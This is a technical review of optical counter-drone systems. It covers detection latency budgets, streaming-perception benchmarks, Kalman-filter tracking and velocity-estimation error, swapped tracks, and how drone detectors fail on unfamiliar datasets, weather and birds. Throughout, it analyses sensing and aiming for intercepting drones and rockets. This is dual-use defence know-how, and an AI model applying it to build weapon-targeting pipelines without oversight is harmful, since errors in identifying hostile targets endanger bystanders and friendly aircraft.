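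A system with a low average computing time can still miss a hard deadline, after which its answer is worthless. The risk of missing the deadline grows with the number of steps. If each of five steps is late in 1 per cent of runs, independently of the others, at least one is late in 4.9 per cent of runs. Heat or a busy memory can delay several steps in the same run. If each step is still late equally often, late runs are then rarer but the delays are longer.

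Unlike most papers, *Real-Time Source-Free Object Detection* reports the 90th and 99th percentile times as well as the median. But its timings cover only the network, which does nearly the same calculations for every image, and exclude copying, preparation and NMS, which vary more. At 60 frames per second, a delay that occurs once an hour affects one frame in 216,000. This is too rare to change the 99th percentile, and the delay would probably not appear in a test of a few thousand frames.

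### Two latency budgets

The first time budget assumes an ordinary camera at 60 frames per second and YOLO26s running on a T4 without NMS. It covers the time from when an object comes into view until its box is ready for the tracker. The slow case assumes that the object has just missed the start of a frame and that the computing steps take twice as long as usual.

| Step | Typical | Slow case | Basis |
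|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next frame | 8.3 ms | 16.7 ms | Calculated from the frame rate |
| Exposure | 4 ms | 4 ms | Assumption, for daylight |
| Readout and transfer to the computer | 10 ms | 10 ms | Assumption |
| Decoding, shrinking and copying to the GPU | 2 ms | 4 ms | Assumption |
| Running the network | 2.5 ms | 5 ms | Jocher and colleagues; slow case assumed |
| Copying back and passing on the boxes | 0.5 ms | 1 ms | Assumption |
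| **Total** | **27.3 ms** | **40.7 ms** | |

The network takes 2.5 ms, or 9 per cent of the typical total. Removing that time entirely would save less than using a camera at 120 frames per second, which would cut the average wait by 4.2 ms. On the Jetson, a prediction takes about 14 ms. If that figure includes preparation and output, it would replace the last three rows of the table and raise the total to about 36 ms.

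The second budget combines the fastest published parts: a modern event camera and SSLA-Det. Nobody appears to have built and timed this combination. The favourable case has bright light, a still camera and few events from anything but the object. The harder case has dim light and a moving camera.

| Step | Favourable | Harder | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel response | 0.005 ms | 3 ms | Lopes and colleagues for bright light; Qin and colleagues' "a few milliseconds" for low light |
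| Gathering enough events | 1 ms | 5 ms | Assumption, based on the windows of Magrini and colleagues and of Alberico and colleagues |
| Transfer from the sensor | 0.2 ms | 0.2 ms | Hao and colleagues, citing earlier work |
| Computing | 0.002 ms | 4.9 ms | Hao and colleagues; harder case calculated for 810 events per millisecond |
| Passing on the boxes | 0.1 ms | 0.1 ms | Assumption |
| **Total** | **1.3 ms** | **13.2 ms** | |

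In the harder case, the camera sends 4,050 events in 5 ms. One core needs 9.9 ms to process them, so it finishes 4.9 ms after the last one arrives. In the favourable case, computing takes almost no time, and the total depends mainly on how long the camera gathers events. For a total below a millisecond, the detector would have to recognise an object from less than 0.7 ms of events. The accuracy scores for SSLA-Det do not show whether it can.

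The difference between the two cameras' detection times is negligible for a drone 20 seconds away, but a rocket fired from 10 m at 300 m/s arrives in 33 ms. The ordinary camera typically takes 27.3 ms, which leaves less than 6 ms for tracking, authorisation and action. In its slow case, the rocket hits before the first detection is ready. The event camera would leave about 32 ms in the favourable case and 20 ms in the harder one, if its less accurate detector picks up the rocket.

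## Estimating where the object is and where it will be

A detection describes the scene when the sensor recorded it, so it is already out of date when the rest of the system receives it. The ordinary camera and detector in the first latency budget typically take 27.3 ms to deliver a box. In that time, a 0.5 m wide drone flying at 50 m/s moves 1.4 m, almost three times its width, and a rocket at 300 m/s moves 8.2 m. To hit either one, the system has to estimate how the object is moving and predict where it will be. The prediction has to cover both the detection delay and the time the interceptor takes to arrive.

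### Scoring a detection when it arrives

Ordinary accuracy tests hide this problem because they compare a detector's boxes with the correct boxes for the same image, however long the detector took. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) proposed a test that plays a video at normal speed and, at each new frame, scores the detector's latest finished output against the correct boxes for that frame. The resulting score, streaming AP, falls when the detector makes mistakes and when it is late. In an example from *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022), a slow detector is still working on the first frame when the second arrives. Its boxes for the first frame are therefore scored against the correct boxes for the third, and it never processes the second.

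Li, Wang and Ramanan tested detectors on videos of city driving at 30 frames per second. An accurate detector that took about 700 ms per image fell from an AP of 38.0 in the ordinary test to a streaming AP of 6.2. A fast detector that finished each image in 31 ms, just within the frame interval, scored 6.0 because it worked on images shrunk to a fifth of their original size and found almost no small objects. The best single detector took 57 ms and scored 12.0. Its score rose to 13.0 when the processor sometimes waited for a new frame instead of starting on one that would soon be out of date.

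Prediction raised the score more than this scheduling change did. Matching boxes between frames and projecting them forward raised it to 16.7 and took less than 2 ms on an ordinary processor. Because prediction compensated for part of the delay, switching to a slower, more accurate detector raised the score further, to 17.8. In a simulation with unlimited GPUs, the detector could start on every frame as it arrived, but the score rose only to 20.3 because each frame still took just as long to process.

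The hardware was a consumer GPU from 2017, and a 700 ms detector is an extreme case. Current detectors are much faster, but the test remains useful because it measures what the rest of the system receives. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) extends the test to 3D positions. Li, Wang and Ramanan also describe a version that requires predicting the scene at a later time, t + η, where η is the delay of whatever acts on the output. For an intercept, η would include the interceptor's flight time.

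### Training a detector to predict ahead

Event-camera detectors also lag behind the scene. In September 2026, Sen and colleagues applied streaming AP to these detectors and presented their own, ChronoFuse, which learns to compensate for its delay. It builds on RVT, which they timed at 29.9 ms on average. RVT turns each window of events into feature maps, which are grids of numbers that describe the shapes in the scene. ChronoFuse stores the maps from the previous window and combines them with the current ones, so that the last part of the network can use the change between them. This step adds 0.84 ms. The network is trained to predict the boxes 33.33 ms after the window ends, without receiving the events in between.

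The team scored every detector as if its output arrived 33.33 ms late, which is one frame interval at 30 frames per second. This delay is realistic for RVT but shorter than the average for two rival detectors, which took 38 and 48 ms. The recordings came from three datasets. One shows road traffic, another shows birds and insects, and the third, *FRED* (2025), has more than seven hours of event recordings of five drone models, from mini-drones to commercial ones.

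| Detector | Road traffic | Drones (FRED) | Birds and insects |
|---|---|---|---|
| RVT, scored with no delay | 47.39 | 46.82 | 38.41 |
| RVT, 33.33 ms late | 43.17 | 26.88 | 1.94 |
| Best standard detector, 33.33 ms late | 43.59 | 27.17 | 2.25 |
| RVT with constant-velocity prediction | 44.72 | 39.75 | 3.97 |
| RVT with a Kalman filter | 45.55 | 39.98 | 7.91 |
| ChronoFuse | 46.20 | 44.99 | 20.95 |

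The delay lowered the score by about 4 points on road traffic, 20 on drones and 36 on birds and insects, which are tiny in the image and can move by a large part of their own width in one interval. Even the correct boxes for the road recordings got only 72.96 out of 100 when the team scored them 33.3 ms late.

Streaming AP averages scores over several overlap thresholds, where overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. On the drones, late RVT still scored 76.22 at the loosest threshold, an overlap of one half, but only 12.25 at three quarters. RVT was therefore still detecting most of the drones, but its boxes trailed behind them. Such boxes may be accurate enough to turn a camera toward a drone but useless for aiming.

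Simple prediction recovered about two thirds of the loss on drones, and ChronoFuse recovered about nine tenths. But learned prediction depends on the speeds in its training data. Playing the FRED recordings at four times normal speed reduced the score of a ChronoFuse trained only at normal speed from 44.88 to 5.57. A version trained on mixed speeds scored 23.21. ChronoFuse also predicts for one fixed delay, while real delays vary.

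Chu, Zhang and colleagues published a stricter test in *Nature Communications* in 2026. It drops fixed frames, so the program starts on the newest events as soon as it finishes its last computation. The test checks the program's latest answer against the object's true position 500 times per second. According to the project's code page, ispc-lab's *STARE*, accuracy fell by more than 50 per cent compared with the usual test, and some fast programs overtook slower ones that had ranked above them. Westwell (2026), a company that took part in the study, gives the same figure. The programs had an easier task than a detector, because each was told where its object was at the start and only had to follow it.

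The team also connected the programs to a robot arm that played table tennis. The best one returned 7 balls out of 20, and a 55 per cent increase in latency made the robot miss every ball. Twenty balls per program is a small sample, but the direction of the result agrees with the recordings. The team removed 61 per cent of the accuracy loss by running a slow, accurate network alongside a small, fast one that corrects the slow network's answers between updates, and by adjusting the input when events are sparse.

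Fresh measurements can work better than extrapolation. *Low-latency automotive vision with event cameras*, a 2024 paper by Gehrig and Scaramuzza, describes a detector that analyses an ordinary image and then updates the result with events that arrive afterwards. Accounting for the image network's 12.7 ms processing time lowered the detector's average precision (AP) by only 0.3 points over the full test. In the gaps between images, the detector's AP was 43.8, 6.7 points higher than that of an image detector that extrapolated from its earlier boxes.

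### Tracks and the Kalman filter

The simplest of these predictions need a track, which links an object's detections over time and includes an estimate of its position and velocity. Many trackers wait for several detections in a row before they accept a track, so that a single false detection does not create a track. At 60 frames per second, waiting for three detections adds a delay of 33 ms after the first.

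Most trackers update the estimate with a Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. The filter stores x, its best estimate of the object's position and velocity, and P, a table of how uncertain each of those numbers is and how their errors are related. *Observation-Centric SORT* (Cao, Pang and colleagues, 2022) describes the two steps the filter repeats.

The first step predicts the object's state at the time of the next measurement:

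- x⁻ = F x
- P⁻ = F P Fᵀ + Q

F contains the rule for motion, usually that the new position is the old position plus velocity times the time elapsed. Q adds uncertainty, because the object may not have flown straight. The second step corrects the prediction with the new measurement, z:

- K = P⁻ Hᵀ (H P⁻ Hᵀ + R)⁻¹
- x = x⁻ + K (z − H x⁻)
- P = (I − K H) P⁻

H selects the part of the state that the sensor measures, such as position without velocity. R is the measurement uncertainty, and I is the identity matrix. The bracketed term in the second line is the difference between the sensor's measurement and the filter's prediction. The gain, K, sets how much of that difference the filter uses to correct its prediction.

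Suppose an object is 100 m away and closing at 50 m/s. After 20 ms, the filter predicts a distance of 99 m with an uncertainty of 0.2 m, and the sensor measures 99.3 m with an uncertainty of 0.1 m. The gain is 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.8, so the new estimate is 99 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 99.24 m. Its uncertainty is 0.09 m, less than that of either the prediction or the measurement. The filter also lowers its estimate of the closing speed a little, because the object was further away than predicted.

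With a small Q, the filter relies heavily on its straight-line prediction, which smooths out noise but makes it slow to follow a turn. Raising Q makes it follow turns more quickly, but also makes it follow measurement errors. No setting is right for both a drone that cruises and a drone that swerves, but some systems run several filters side by side and give the most weight to the one that currently fits best.

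This estimation takes very little computing. Cao and colleagues' tracker processed more than 700 frames per second on one processor, or up to 1.4 ms per frame, not counting detection. That would exceed a millisecond, but dedicated code tracking a few objects could be much faster. The time needed to collect the measurements is the harder limit.

### Why a trajectory takes time to observe

Velocity is a change in position over time, so small errors in position become large errors in velocity when the time is short. Suppose a system measures the position of an object twice, δt apart, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of σ. It estimates the velocity as the difference divided by δt. The errors of the two measurements combine to √2 σ, so the error in the velocity is

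σ_v = √2 σ / δt

If a system calculates velocity from two position measurements taken δt apart, each with an independent error of σ, the velocity error is √2σ/δt. With σ = 0.1 m and δt = 1 ms, that is about 141 m/s. Even a good camera, one that measures direction to within 0.1 milliradians, has a sideways error of 0.1 m for an object 1 km away. The system could not tell whether a drone flying at 50 m/s was moving left or right, and a faster processor would produce the estimate sooner without making it more accurate.

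More measurements over a longer time make a large difference. If the system takes N measurements at even intervals over a time T and fits a straight line to them, the error in the slope is σ divided by the square root of Σ(tᵢ − t̄)², where tᵢ is the time of each measurement and t̄ is their average. For a large N, that sum is close to N T² / 12, which gives

σ_v ≈ √12 σ / (T √N)

One hundred measurements over 0.1 s, each with the same 0.1 m error, give a velocity error of about 0.35 m/s, four hundred times smaller than the error from two measurements a millisecond apart.

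Observation time (T) affects the velocity error more than the number of measurements (N) does, because the error is inversely proportional to T but only to the square root of N. A sensor that took all hundred measurements in one millisecond would have an error of 35 m/s. It would need a million independent measurements, or one per nanosecond, to reduce the error to 0.35 m/s in that time.

Alberico and colleagues observed the effect with real table-tennis balls. They measured the ball every 5 ms and predicted where it would land. The typical error was 0.78 m after 10 ms of observation, 0.38 m after 20 ms, 0.24 m after 33 ms, and 0.15 m when they kept updating the prediction for up to 0.2 s. A camera at 30 frames per second would have supplied only two measurements in 33 ms, and with those the error was 0.41 m. The event camera did better here because it collected more measurements in the same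 time.

The formulas assume that the object flies straight at a constant speed, that the timestamps are exact, and that each error is independent of the others. In practice, errors often persist from one measurement to the next. A constant error, such as one from a slightly misaligned camera mount, shifts every position by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the estimated velocity, but the aim is still off. A slowly changing error is worse because it looks like motion. If vehicle sway or a drifting detection box shifts the measured position by 0.1 m over 0.1 s, the estimated velocity is off by 1 m/s, and taking more measurements in that time does not correct it.

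If each error has a correlation of 0.9 with the one a millisecond earlier, the velocity error from two measurements falls from 141 to about 45 m/s, because much of the error is common to both and cancels. The velocity error from a hundred measurements rises from 0.35 to about 1.3 m/s, because the measurements are no longer independent. Alberico and colleagues' results may show a similar effect. Going from two measurements to six should cut the velocity error about sixfold if the errors are independent, but their landing error fell only about threefold between 10 and 33 ms. Errors in the ball's starting position could also explain part of this difference.

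Radar avoids some of this because it measures closing speed directly. It still has to estimate sideways velocity from successive direction measurements, and that velocity determines whether an incoming object hits or passes by.

A system can also estimate sideways velocity more quickly at short distances. An angular error of 0.1 milliradians is a position error of 0.1 m at 1 km but only 3.5 mm at 35 m, where two measurements a millisecond apart would give the sideways velocity to about 5 m/s. This matters for a rocket fired from across a street, which arrives in 117 ms and would leave a system that observed it for 100 ms only 17 ms to act. For the drone that is 20 seconds away, 100 ms of observation would use only 0.5% of the available time.

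### How errors grow with prediction time

An error in velocity causes a miss that grows in proportion to the prediction time, τ. An acceleration, a, that is not included in the prediction causes a miss of ½aτ², so doubling the prediction time quadruples the miss. The table compares the two misses for the velocity errors calculated above and an acceleration of 20 m/s², about twice that of gravity.

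| Prediction time | Velocity error of 141 m/s | Velocity error of 0.35 m/s | Unknown acceleration of 20 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 1.4 m | 0.003 m | 0.001 m |
| 100 ms | 14 m | 0.03 m | 0.1 m |
| 0.5 s | 71 m | 0.17 m | 2.5 m |
| 1 s | 141 m | 0.35 m | 10 m |
| 2 s | 283 m | 0.7 m | 40 m |

After 0.5 s, the manoeuvre causes a miss of 2.5 m, five times the width of a 0.5 m drone. Better measurements before the turn would not have helped, because the estimate of the drone's initial velocity was already almost perfect. Saving a millisecond of computing time shortens the prediction from 500 to 499 ms, which reduces the miss by only 1 cm.

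Longer observation can make the velocity estimate worse when the object is turning. A straight line fitted over a time T gives the velocity at the middle of that period, T/2 ago. With an acceleration of 20 m/s², this lag causes an error of 1 m/s for a window of 0.1 s and 10 m/s for a window of 1 s. If the system measures position once per millisecond with an independent error of 0.1 m, a window of about 70 ms minimises the combined error from noise and lag, at around 0.9 m/s.

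The filter could also estimate the acceleration, but this takes still more observation. For a curve fitted to N measurements over a time T, the error in the acceleration is about √720 σ / (T² √N). With a hundred measurements over 0.1 s, the error is 27 m/s², which is larger than the acceleration of the turn. With two hundred over 0.2 s, it falls to about 5 m/s², so the system could be fairly confident that the drone was turning. A drone that began its turn at the start of those 0.2 s would by then be 0.4 m off its old course.

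Some objects, such as an unguided rocket whose motor has burnt out, are much easier to predict because their motion depends on gravity and drag. Ignoring gravity would cause a miss of 1.2 m after 0.5 s, but its strength and direction are known in advance and can be included in F. Drag is less certain because it depends on the rocket's shape and speed.

A multirotor drone has to change its rotor speeds before it can turn or climb, so measuring them could in principle give some warning of a change in its path, though not of what the pilot will decide next. *Event-Only Drone Trajectory Forecasting with RPM-Modulated Kalman Filtering* (2026) describes a filter that takes rotor speed into account and tests it on FRED, whose recordings include rain, night flights and insects that could be mistaken for drones.

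An interceptor that receives updates in flight or carries its own sensor needs an accurate prediction only until the next correction. Close-in systems on vehicles avoid long predictions by waiting until the projectile is near. In either case, the remaining error depends on how late the last correction can come.

### Why one camera measures distance poorly

The calculations so far used positions in metres, but a single camera measures angles. To convert drift across the image into sideways speed, the system multiplies by the distance, so a 10 per cent error in distance causes a 10 per cent error in speed. It also makes the predicted arrival time wrong.

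If the object's true width is known, its distance is roughly that width divided by the angle it covers in radians. A small error in the measured width causes about the same percentage error in the distance. Through the 5-degree lens, the 0.5 m drone at 1 km was 22 pixels wide, so a box one pixel too wide or too narrow puts the distance off by about 4.5 per cent, or 45 m. Through the 60-degree lens, where the drone was about 2 pixels wide, the same one-pixel error could double the estimate or cut it by a third. A drone's apparent width also changes when it turns or tilts to accelerate.

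The estimated time to arrival depends less on the object's true size. It equals the object's apparent width divided by the rate at which that width is growing, so the true size cancels out. But the growth is slow at first: at 1 km and 50 m/s, the 22-pixel drone widens by only 1.1 pixels per second. If the width measured in each frame has an independent error of half a pixel, a camera at 60 frames per second would measure that rate to within about 20 per cent after one second. The predicted time to arrival would then be 20 seconds, give or take four.

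A second camera makes it possible to measure distance by triangulation, using the difference between the two cameras' directions to the object. The distance error is about R² σ_θ / B, where R is the distance, σ_θ is the error in the difference between the directions and B is the spacing between the cameras. With cameras 2 m apart on a vehicle and a σ_θ of 0.1 milliradians, the distance error is 6 cm at 35 m but 50 m at 1 km. Two cameras are therefore useful for the last part of a rocket's flight, but distant drones require radar or a laser rangefinder.

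### Swapped tracks

With several objects in view, the tracker also has to match each new detection to a track. It usually predicts where each tracked object should be, measures how well every detection fits every prediction, and chooses the set of pairs with the best total fit. This works well when the objects are further apart than the prediction errors. When two drones cross or fly close together, both pairings may fit about equally well, and the tracker can swap the drones' tracks.

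A gap in the detections makes this much more likely. If a building hides an object, or the detector misses it, the Kalman filter skips the correction step and relies on prediction alone. Cao and colleagues show that the error then grows quickly. In a standard set of pedestrian videos, people moved on average only 1.93 pixels horizontally between frames, so a one-pixel error in position can produce an error in velocity almost as large as the velocity itself. After ten frames without a detection, a one-pixel error becomes about 14 pixels, which is most of the width of the 22-pixel drone. Higher frame rates do not solve this, because the object moves even less between frames while the error in its position stays the same.

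When an object reappears, their tracker draws a path from the object's last detection to the new one and reruns the filter along it, which removes much of the error that built up during the gap. The tracker also checks whether each possible match would require a sudden change of direction. These steps improved tracking of dancers, who cross and turn constantly. However, if the tracker matches the new detection to the wrong track, it computes a smooth, plausible path between two different objects.

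Other trackers compare appearance as well as position. This helps them tell apart pedestrians in different clothes, but Cao and colleagues note that it falls short in crowded scenes and when objects look alike. Two drones of the same model look identical, as do almost any two drones that are only 2 pixels wide in the image.

A swap may not matter much if every object in the group is hostile, but it matters a great deal in mixed traffic because later steps attach their conclusions to the track. If the system has judged one track hostile and another friendly, a swap gives each aircraft the other's classification. Both tracks can then continue smoothly with accurate positions and velocities, so the mistake would not show in those numbers.

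## Recognising a threat outside the test data

An object's position and speed are not enough to identify it. Detectors recognise drones well in images that resemble their training data, but often much less well in others. In *Beyond Clear Skies* (Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch, 2026), the average precision of seven drone detectors fell from 94 to 44 when they were tested on an unfamiliar set of images.

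### Three questions about an object

Recognising a threat means deciding whether an object is there, what kind of object it is and whether it is hostile. A system can detect an object only if it contrasts with its background. Identifying its kind takes more pixels, because the system has to make out its shape, movement or heat pattern. Whether it is hostile depends on who is flying it and why, and an image often contains no evidence of either.

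In Ukraine, both armies fly the same Chinese consumer quadcopters, such as DJI's Mavic. If half the Mavics over a stretch of the front are friendly, a network that recognises every Mavic but treats them all as hostile is wrong about half of them. A sharper camera helps only if the two sides mark their drones differently, and either side can copy the other's markings.

Intent is just as hard to judge in peacetime. In its report on a trial at Oslo airport, INTERPOL (2022) notes that most drones entering restricted airspace do so by accident, and that it is very difficult to tell during an incident whether one is a threat. A hobbyist who has strayed over a runway and someone planning an attack may fly the same drone along the same path.

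For some objects, knowing the type is almost enough to identify a threat. A rocket on course for a vehicle is a threat whoever fired it. The Shahed, a one-way attack drone that Russia launches at Ukraine, has a distinctive triangular wing. If friendly forces in the area fly nothing similar, recognising that shape is nearly enough to identify the drone as hostile. Image recognition is therefore well suited to interceptors that hunt Shaheds.

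The word "identification" can be misread as deciding whether a drone is hostile. *Methods for Assessing the Effectiveness of Modern Counter Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Brewczyński, Życzkowski and colleagues, 2024) uses it to mean recognising a drone's model, which helps security services estimate its speed and flight time.

### What a benchmark score hides

To calculate AP, testers run a detector on a fixed set of labelled images. They count a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true box by more than a set limit, then sort the detections by confidence score, highest first. At each point in the list, they calculate precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). AP is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall.

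AP therefore covers every possible confidence threshold, but a system in use runs at only one. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) trained a large network called YOLOv8l on CST Anti-UAV, a collection of thermal videos. It scored an AP of 74.7 on the collection's test videos with a lenient overlap limit of a quarter. At the confidence threshold the team used, it still missed 54 per cent of the drones, though only 3 per cent of its detections were false. A smaller version missed 42 per cent at the same threshold, but 37 per cent of its detections were false.

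Scoring each image separately also hides when misses happen. A detector that misses a drone in every other frame can have the same recall as one that loses it for the second half of a clip. A tracker could easily fill the single-frame gaps but would lose the drone in the second case. The Anti-UAV Challenge, a competition in finding and following drones, partly addresses this by adding a tracking score. According to *A Simple Detector with Frame Dynamics is a Strong Tracker* (2025), that score includes a penalty for losing a target that is still present. The competition's clips have at most 1,500 frames, or one minute at 25 frames per second.

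Test sets also contain little empty sky, because people select clips that have something in them. The CST test set has 70,214 frames, which last 47 minutes at its frame rate. Suppose a detector falsely reports a drone in one frame every ten minutes. It would make about five errors in the whole test, too few to affect the score. On a camera running continuously, it would produce 144 false alarms a day.

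A score can also be too high because the test images closely resemble the training images. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so if the testers divide frames at random, the network is tested on scenes it has practically memorised. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) compared two ways of dividing a dataset of people filmed from the air. With the published division, the detector found 32.7 per cent of the people. It found 12.3 per cent when tested on blocks of related images that it had never trained on. The comparison is exploratory, because the team had chosen part of its method using some of the held-out frames.

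*How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) found a similar effect in a program that tells two drone models apart by their radio signals. Its F1 score fell from 74 to 46 per cent, about as good as guessing, when it was tested on whole recordings absent from training. There were only four recordings of each drone model, so the program had probably learned to recognise the recordings rather than the drones. The same mechanism applies to images, though they may be less prone to it than radio signals.

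Dividing the data by recording fixes much of the problem. *A2A-UAV* (2026), a dataset of drones filmed from other drones, divides its 105,294 samples this way, though they come from only 109 groups of recordings. All 15 of its drone types appear in both the training and the test data, so a good score would show that a detector can cope with new flights, but not whether it can cope with a new type of drone.

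### What happens when the dataset changes

A stricter test uses a dataset that other people recorded in other places. In the visible-light study that opened this section, Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch trained the seven detectors on computer-generated images plus a small share of real ones from the DUT Anti-UAV dataset. On average, the detectors missed 10 per cent of the drones in test images from DUT and 47 per cent in LRDDv1, a dataset of more distant drones that they had not trained on.

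Part of the fall is due to distance rather than unfamiliarity, because more distant drones are harder to detect in any dataset. Box placement also affects the score. When the required overlap between predicted and annotated boxes is lowered from a half to a quarter, the average AP on LRDDv1 rises from 44 to 61. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) adds that datasets often name or divide objects differently, so a detector can lose points for a sensible answer. Drone tests with a single class avoid most of that problem, but some annotators draw the box tightly around the drone's body while others include the arms and propeller blur.

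The thermal study compared three datasets using the lenient limit of a quarter. CST covers towns, mountains, forest and water. H2 shows a harbour and a university campus, and LRDDv3 contains footage of drones taken from another drone.

| Trained on | AP on CST | AP on H2 | AP on LRDDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CST | 74.7 | 73.2 | 1.0 |
| H2 | 29.1 | 68.5 | 0.2 |
| LRDDv3 | 42.6 | 74.6 | 41.8 |

A network trained on H2 was less than half as accurate on CST as one trained on CST. But the network trained on CST did slightly better on H2 than H2's own network, so changing the dataset does not always reduce accuracy, and training on varied scenes can matter more than training on the place where the detector will be used. Lenhard and colleagues suggest that the scores near zero arise partly because LRDDv3 shows temperature in artificial colours while the other two datasets use shades of grey. If so,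 a change in how a camera displays heat could disable a detector that otherwise works well.

Changing the camera can lower a detector's score even when everything else stays nearly the same. H2 contains the same flights filmed with two thermal cameras, a FLIR and an InfraTec. On the InfraTec images, a network trained on them scored 69.0, while one trained on the FLIR images scored only 45.9. The gap was much smaller on the FLIR images, where the network trained on them scored 62.5 and the one trained on the InfraTec images scored 61.4. In one FLIR sequence, the image's contrast changed abruptly, apparently because the camera adjusted itself automatically, and the detector lost a drone that was still visible.

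The choice of network affected scores much less than the choice of training data. Seven networks trained on CST scored between 64.8 and 75.9 on its test videos, whereas one network trained on five different sets of images scored between 13.1 and 74.7. Buyers comparing products may therefore learn more from the training data than from the network version.

### Range, background, weather and birds

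The thermal study also broke down the misses by condition for the network trained and tested on CST, and these figures show how much performance varies even without a change of dataset.

| Condition in the CST test videos | Drones missed |
|---|---|
| Over water | 12% |
| Against the sky | 22% |
| Among buildings | 64% |
| In other urban scenes | 68% |
| Normal heat contrast | 38% |
| Background about as warm as the drone | 65% |
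| Drone roughly 16 to 32 pixels across | 34% |
| Drone less than about 8 pixels across | 71% |

A distant drone above a town is often both small and low in contrast, so the figures do not isolate the effect of each condition. The pattern still makes physical sense. Brewczyński and colleagues put the average temperature of a clear sky at −60 to −40 °C and that of a flying drone at 20 to 80 °C. A drone therefore stands out strongly against a clear sky, even at night, but a sunlit wall can be as warm as the drone in front of it.

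The network missed 69 per cent of drones more than 32 pixels across, about twice the share it missed in the next size group down. These large drones made up at most 1 per cent of the dataset, so the network had little chance to learn to recognise them. A detector trained to find distant drones could therefore fail when one comes close and the defence has least time to respond.

Bad weather is harder to assess because people rarely record drones in it. Of the eleven datasets of real images that Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch list, only two include rain or snow, and they show it mainly as overcast sky or snow on the ground. The team therefore rendered the same simulated flights in clear and bad weather. Snow raised the share of missed drones by 15.8 percentage points and fog raised it by 12.7, while the share of false detections hardly changed. An operator would notice nothing wrong, because the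 screen shows no detections both when the system misses a drone and when the sky is empty.

Training on simulated bad weather raised AP on the unfamiliar LRDDv1 images by an average of 12.7 points, but barely changed the share of drones missed. The boxes and confidence scores became more accurate for drones the detectors were already finding. In real recordings from a fixed camera, a detector designed for cluttered scenes missed 31 per cent of the drones in summer and 21 per cent in winter, probably because the trees had more leaves in summer.

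In Lenhard and colleagues' test on another long-range dataset, cutting each image into overlapping tiles reduced the share of very small drones missed from 74 to 43 per cent. It also raised the share of false detections from 24 to 43 per cent and increased computing time from 12 ms to more than 50 ms.

Birds are the most common source of confusion in an ordinary sky. The visible-light images in a 2025 drone-or-bird competition contain about 30,000 birds and 36,000 drones, according to *EGD-YOLO* (2025). Near-equal numbers help a network learn the difference, but few places have as many drones as birds, so at the same error rate, birds would cause a much larger share of the alarms in use. *SimD3* (2026) reports that detectors trained with added simulated birds still had difficulty with two unfamiliar sets of real images and failed on drones that covered very few pixels.

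### What field trials have measured

Field trials test the whole system in a real place, but most involve a mixture of sensors. INTERPOL and the Norwegian police tested 17 counter-drone systems over three days in September 2021 while Oslo airport stayed open. Several of the systems included cameras, but always with radar or radio receivers, so the results do not show what a camera can do alone.

One system that combined radio, radar and cameras took 39, 45 and 273 seconds to locate the drone on three flights. Timing began at the start of each test, so these figures may include periods when the drone was too low to see. Over the 25 minutes of flying, the system gave one false alarm and lost the drone for more than 11 seconds five times. Another system, which combined radio and cameras, detected the drone on all three flights but never located it.

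The trial gave a system 50 points for detecting a drone and deducted 3 for each false alarm, so one detection outweighed sixteen false alarms. That scoring may suit an airport that only needs a warning, but it would be a poor way to choose a system that fires. The results were probably better than a customer would get, both because the drones were unmodified consumer models and because the makers' own staff operated the detection equipment.

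Larger trials have released even less about accuracy. *Section 383 Update and UAS Detection System Process* (Lyons and Patterson, 2024) describes tests by the US aviation regulator at five airports, with 14,772 drone flights and 21 detection technologies, including visible-light and infrared cameras. The presentation reports that 62 per cent of the technologies completed the programme, but gives no detection or false-alarm rates. The European project COURAGEOUS tested 24 systems on about 180 flights in four countries. Brewczyński and colleagues say that the full results are confidential, partly at the makers' request, and that the tests were meant to check the test method rather than rank the products.

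Janes (2023) quotes Geert De Cubber, who led COURAGEOUS, as calling companies' claims to detect 90 or 95 per cent of drones "worthless" without a standard test. COURAGEOUS has since published a European pre-standard for testing detection, tracking and identification, according to CUAS Hub's *Project COURAGEOUS publishes pre-standard for counter-UAS testing methodology*. *An Objective-Driven Test Method for Comparative Performance Evaluation of Commercial DTI Solutions* (2024) describes another method, which scores each component as well as the complete system and would let testers separate a camera's contribution from a radar's. However, testers can use a standard method without publishing the results. Independent accuracy figures for a purely optical system in the field still appear to be missing, so buyers have only makers' figures for those products.

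### Unfamiliar objects and confidence scores

No training set contains every flying object, and a network's low error rate on familiar objects gives little indication of how it will classify a new one. *BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* (2025) describes a camera system that protects birds of prey at wind turbines. Its classifier mistook 1.1 per cent of other objects for birds and 0.7 per cent of birds for something else. Including images of paragliders from a nearby airfield significantly increased the false alarms, because a paraglider can look like a bird in silhouette.

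One reason is the way many classifiers calculate confidence. The network gives each class a raw score, z, and converts it to a probability:

p(class) = e^z(class) / (sum of e^z over all classes)

Suppose a network must classify every image as a drone, bird or aircraft, with no option for "none of these". A clear image of a drone gets raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, which makes the probability of "drone" 94 per cent. A balloon gets 1, −2 and −3, so the evidence for every class is much weaker. The probability of "drone" is still 94 per cent, because the formula that converts scores to probabilities depends only on the differences between the scores.

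Detectors in the YOLO family score each class separately, which avoids this problem. With the usual formula, 1 / (1 + e^−z), the drone would get 98 per cent and the balloon 73 per cent. The balloon now scores lower, but still far above the 25 per cent threshold used in the thermal study.

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the network is right. For example, out of 100 detections with a confidence of 90 per cent, 90 should be correct. Calibration can be good on test data and poor elsewhere. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 detections at each site.

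| Confidence | Detections | Correct at the test site | Correct at a new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 570 (95%) | 420 (70%) |
| 75% | 300 | 225 (75%) | 150 (50%) |
| 55% | 100 | 55 (55%) | 30 (30%) |

The confidence scores match the results exactly at the test site but are 25 points too high in every row at the new site. A rule that acts only on detections scored above 90 per cent would act on 600 at each site, and operators would see the same high scores, but the number of wrong detections would rise from 30 to 180.

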